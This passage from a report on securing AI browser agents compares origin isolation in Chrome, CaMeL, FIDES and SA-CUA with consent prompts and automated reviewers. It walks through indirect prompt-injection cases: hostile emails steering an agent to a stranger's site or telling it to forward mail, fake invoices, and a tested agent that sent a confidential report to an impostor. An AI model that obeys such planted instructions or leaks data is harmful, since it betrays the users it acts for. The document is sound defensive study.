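2. The browser withholds content from all other origins. If a page contains a frame from an unrelated origin, such as an advertisement, the user sees the frame but the model doesn't.
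3. The variant of the User Alignment Critic that checks each new origin also does so when a page sends the browser there by itself.
4. Ordinary code restricts the web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones, because an address can carry private data out. This should stop the Wikipedia trick.

The agent can send what it has read only to read-writable origins. It can also use pages that the user has deliberately shared with it. Chrome divides the agent's other tool calls into reads and writes.

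For the invoice, the agent would probably need read-write access to the mailbox as well as the supplier's website, even though it only has to read the mail, because searching the mailbox takes clicking and typing. It couldn't easily avoid this by writing the address of a search page, since a page inside someone's mailbox isn't a public address. A hostile email could then tell the agent to forward other messages from the mailbox. A separate mail tool that could read but not send would close this gap.

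The design also relies on AI judgement to decide which origins are relevant. A web page can't communicate directly with the gating function, but the planning model that proposes the origins has read the page. Suppose a hostile email directed the agent to harlowpaper-billing.example, a site unrelated to the supplier. A model given only the address and the user's request could easily judge it relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted in early 2026 that it was unclear how Chrome determined relevance and how well its method withstood malicious input.

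### How much of the design Chrome has built

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate category for sites the agent could read but not act on. Parker explained that the balance was hard to get right before Google had seen how people's tasks ran into the limits.

Outside tests are consistent with that account. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Chrome with Gemini to summarise a page containing a frame from another origin, the browser agent read the frame. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas's agent mode did the same. But the tester had opened the page and asked about it, so Chrome may have treated the whole page as shared. The test doesn't show how Chrome would handle an advertisement in the middle of an auto browse task.

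The other browsers in the study gave the AI no frame contents, even from the page's own origin. Firefox was the most restrictive, since its assistant received only the main page's text, and only after the user clicked "Summarize page". An attacker gains little by hijacking an assistant that can't click or type, but such an assistant couldn't do the invoice task either. Edge kept frame contents from Copilot but let it read other open tabs without asking the user, while Chrome and Claude read them only with the user's permission.

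Google's later statements are general. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, April 2026) reported that the team was tuning the agent's defences on real use and had built more collections of attacks to test them. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) said that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but did not mention a read-only set. The post was for business customers, so it may have left out that detail. One use it suggests, an agent that signs in to several billing websites to collect and reconcile invoices, is close to the example here.

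A settings file in Chrome's published source code (Chromium, 2025) includes switches for checking navigation to new origins. One makes the check apply to whole sites, so that mail.example.com and shop.example.com would presumably count as one place. Another has Chrome request a verdict on each new origin but only record the answer, which is a common way to test a safeguard before enforcing it. Another controls whether Chrome hides embedded frames in the screenshots it takes for the agent. The file doesn't show which switches Google has turned on for users.

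Judging from this evidence, by August 2026 Chrome probably limited which origins the agent could enter, but the division between reading and acting was either unreleased or undocumented.

The same file shows how similar prompts and isolation can be. When the agent tries to open a sensitive site, one switch determines whether Chrome asks the user or refuses. For a new origin, another switch determines whether Chrome asks the user or a server. The trigger is the same whichever way each switch is set, and a developer can decide late in development whether to ask the user.

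### Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text

Origin limits reduce what a deceived agent can do. Some researchers have tried to prevent the deception itself by dividing the agent into two models. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) traces this idea to the programmer Simon Willison. A privileged model plans the task and acts, but reads only trusted content, such as the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Hidden instructions in an email therefore reach only a model that can't act on them.

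This protects the agent's choice of steps but not the information it uses in them. If a fraudster emails a fake invoice, the quarantined model could extract the number and amount on it, and the agent would carry out the correct steps with those false details.

Information-flow control addresses that problem. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the software gives each piece of data a security label, such as "untrusted" for an email from outside. It tracks the labels as the agent works and detects movements of data that break a rule. Labels can spread too far, though. Once a planning model has read one untrusted sentence, a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, and soon the agent can do nothing. Some systems therefore give the planning model a variable in place of the data, so that it can tell the software to put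 an invoice number in a field without seeing the number.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES both work this way, tracking labels and blocking consequential actions that use untrusted data. According to Seip and colleagues, CaMeL's planner writes its plan at the start of the task. FIDES's planner can see results as it goes, but the software hides the untrusted ones. Before a consequential action, FIDES checks that the planner's context is trusted and that the data in the action has a good enough label.

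In the invoice task, a CaMeL-style planner might write a plan to find Harlow Paper's latest message, extract the number and date, open the supplier's site and complete the form. Instructions in an email to visit a stranger's website could not add a step to that plan. But the invoice number also comes from an email, so a strict rule would stop the agent from typing it unless the rule had an exception. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL and FIDES fix their security policies in the system's design, so individual users can't set their own. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and gives the user a say, which brings back the consent prompt.

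Chrome's critic borrows from CaMeL, according to Parker, but Google has separated only the reviewer from untrusted text, not the planner.

Agents that work by looking at the screen are harder to divide into isolated parts. A screenshot mixes the site's own menus with messages that strangers wrote, and nothing in the image shows which is which. A click is also ambiguous, because its effect depends on what is under the pointer.

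### SA-CUA's masked screen

Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA for agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard. It covers ordinary desktop programs as well as websites, and it works in five stages:

1. **Preparation.** The user lists trusted web domains and email contacts. Before each task, a classifier checks whether the request describes the information needed precisely enough for software to verify it. "Install the package that prints colored output to the terminal" passes. "Follow the instructions on screen" goes back to the user, because whoever wrote the screen's content would be defining the task.
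2. **Finding trusted regions.** For each type of page, a model writes rules identifying the parts that only the site's operator controls, such as menus. It sees the page's structure with all the text replaced by its length, so the page can't address it. A later check reads the text but can only delete rules.
3. **Masking.** The software starts with the page's content blacked out and uncovers only the trusted regions. It also uncovers certain items that are too short and regular to contain an instruction, such as a price or a date standing alone, though these could still be false. The planner sees the result and can't click or type in a masked area.
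4. **Reading masked text.** The planner asks a quarantined model for a specific type of answer, such as an email address, a date or a web address. The software refuses free text and gives the planner a variable with its value hidden.
5. **Checking the value.** Before the planner can see the value or use it in a click or a typed entry, the software has to verify it against a trusted source that the value could not have influenced.

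An agent asked for a package that prints coloured text might find the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The software might then query the planner for a package that does this, using only information the model had before the task. If the planner also returns "termcolor", ordinary code confirms the match. Other checks could use the user's own words, a contact book or an official list of packages.

Seip and colleagues explain that asking a second model whether the name looks right isn't enough, because an attacker could put an argument in the name itself, such as "this-is-the-right-package". If the expected value is determined independently and compared by a fixed rule, an attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it. Automated reviewers lack this protection when they read hostile text before deciding.

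Some of the tests resemble the invoice task. In these, the agent had to collect invoices from named vendors and forward them to a colleague in accounts. A fake invoice came from acme-suppliers.com, while the real vendor used acme-supplies.com. The agent also had a list of the open invoices and the addresses they should come from. A company may keep such a list, but few private customers do. Without one, SA-CUA might have no independent source for Harlow Paper's invoice number, and the agent might have to stop.

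### Protection and lost tasks

The researchers compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for agents that use a screen. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B, a relatively small model, as the planner:

| Test | Measure | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 tasks with a harmful step presented as necessary | Tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
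| | Attacks that succeeded at least once in three runs | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 78 tasks with a false value, such as a fake sender | Tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| | Attacks that succeeded at least once in three runs | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 36 ordinary desktop tasks, no attacker | Tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 ordinary website tasks, no attacker | Tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

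On the first test, SA-CUA prevented every attack and completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, it completed 81.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for CaMeL-CUA and 98.5% for the unprotected agent, and no attack succeeded against either protected system.

The 86.2% figure overstates how useful SA-CUA would be in daily life. Most of the tasks in that test asked for something the software could check, partly because the researchers had rewritten them to state the goal clearly. SA-CUA completed about half of ordinary website tasks, while the unprotected agent completed nine in ten. Seip and colleagues attribute part of the loss to tasks that depend on information nobody can check independently. In a separate test on 160 screens, SA-CUA's masking hid all the free text that outsiders could have written, but also 62% to 77% of the trusted items,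 depending on which model wrote the rules.

SA-CUA also needs users to write clear requests. When the classifier rejected a task as too vague, the researchers automatically substituted a clearer version, so the results don't show how often SA-CUA would send back real people's requests or whether those people would know how to rewrite them. On successful tasks, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to run) as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many after savings from reusing repeated text.

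SA-CUA's protection assumes that the trusted websites have not been hacked and that their operators are honest. It also treats the planner's own knowledge as a trusted source. GitHub is trusted too, even though anyone can publish code there, because some tasks were impossible otherwise. SA-CUA protects only against outside manipulation of the agent and doesn't keep the user's information confidential, so the agent could still publish something private in a forum post.

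For the strongest models, the measured benefit may be small. The researchers ran ten of their hardest attacks against Anthropic's models with the company's standard safeguards but without SA-CUA. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a confidential sales report to someone posing as a colleague. Ten attacks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, since a persistent attacker can try thousands. The case for isolation is that its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

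### Where isolation still needs the user

Many isolating designs ask the user what to do when a task needs something the rules forbid. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that agent defences often ask a person to validate an action that violates a policy. CaMeL-CUA and a related system, which hides the untrusted parts of a web page, also turn to the user when a task needs more than a tightly limited answer from untrusted content. The user then has to judge free text that an attacker may have written, which is one of the hardest decisions a prompt can involve. These prompts should be rarer than prompts for every action, but they appear only when a task is stuck, which gives the user a strong reason to approve them.

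Isolation also can't determine whether the user wants an action that it permits. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a discussion among web engineers, records one participant's objection that a site could steer a shopping agent towards a slightly overpriced product that is still under the user's price limit. He argued that any bounds a designer sets will allow some purchases the user doesn't want. He added that a trick that works on one copy of an agent should work on every copy, whereas marketing affects people differently.

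Another participant replied that he would worry less about a shop selling his agent an expensive sweater than about a shop reading his email. He proposed a fixed outer boundary, such as the set of sites an agent can act on, with other safeguards inside it. That boundary limits how bad the worst outcome can be, but a purchase inside it still needs a decision. Seip and colleagues describe the same limit using a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, since often only the seller's own description shows whether the laptop meets it.

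The user may also have to choose the boundary. According to the W3C minutes, one participant suggested that the user confirm at the start of a task that the agent may read and act in, for example, Gmail, and that the browser keep the agent logged out of everything else. Approving a plan would then set a limit that the browser could enforce. The approval would have to expire with the task, or the user would soon have approved access to most of their accounts. Google's proposed restricted sessions for outside agents could enforce such a boundary.

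### The invoice under each design

The invoice task could be set up in three ways. With isolation alone, the browser limits the agent to the mailbox and Harlow Paper's website and never asks the user anything. With prompts alone, the agent can go anywhere the user can, but the browser asks before the agent uses a new site, sends a message or enters the user's details in a form. The form prompt shows the values, where they came from and who will receive them. With both, the user approves the two sites at the start, and the browser limits the agent to those sites and shows the same prompts before the agent sends a message or fills in a form.

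| What goes wrong | Isolation alone | Prompts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the original invoice, not the corrected one | The wrong details go out | The user can notice the date | The user can notice the date |
| The agent enters the subtotal as the total | The wrong figure goes out | The user can notice the label | The user can notice the label |
| An email directs the agent to a stranger's website | The browser refuses to open the site | The user has to reject an unfamiliar address | The browser refuses to open the site |
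| An email tells the agent to forward other messages | The messages go out, unless the agent's mail tool can only read | The user has to refuse, if the browser recognises the action as sending | The browser refuses if the mail tool can only read; otherwise the user has to |
| The supplier's page requests a mobile number | The number goes out | The user can leave it out | The user can leave it out |

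If nothing goes wrong, the user sees no prompts with isolation alone, three with prompts alone (for the mailbox, the supplier's site and the form) and two with both. Adding isolation to prompts therefore removes only one prompt, but it has a bigger benefit. The user no longer has to spot a stranger's website among sites that are usually fine, a rare event that people are bad at catching. They can concentrate on the date, the total and the phone number, which they can judge better than the browser can.

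Even with isolation, the user still relies on prompts to guard against three of the five problems, and a fourth if the agent can send mail. If the user approves the form without reading it, combining prompts with isolation protects no better than isolation alone. Isolation also fails when the boundary is wrong, for example if the user or the gating function accepts harlowpaper-billing.example as the supplier's site. The form prompt then gives the user a second chance to check the address.

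### Prompts, reviewers and isolation side by side

The table compares how the three safeguards handle four sources of harm. Misuse of permitted access means that the agent does something the user wouldn't want with a site and data it is allowed to access. Someone may have deceived the agent, or it may have gone too far.

| | Consent prompts | Automated reviewers | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User error, such as a vague request or a careless approval | Can settle a vague request by asking early, but can't correct a careless approval | Have to guess what the user meant, but can catch some approvals that a careless user would have given | Limits the damage but can't tell what the user meant |
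| Model error, such as a wrong value or a wrong button | Can work if the prompt shows the value and the user checks it | Can catch actions that clearly exceed the request, but may not see where a value came from | Limits the damage, but a wrong value still reaches a permitted site |
| Indirect prompt injection | Weak when the action looks ordinary or the user approves by habit | Often block visible attacks, but miss harm hidden inside a tool and can themselves be deceived | Strongest, because the limits hold even if the agent is deceived, but only for actions outside them |
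| Misuse of permitted access | The only one of the three that can find out whether the user wants the action | Can judge whether an action is normal, but not whether this user minds | Little help inside the boundary, except for designs that also check the values used |
| Main cost | The user's time and attention | Some harmless actions blocked, and decisions the user never sees | Tasks the agent can't do, and the work of setting limits |
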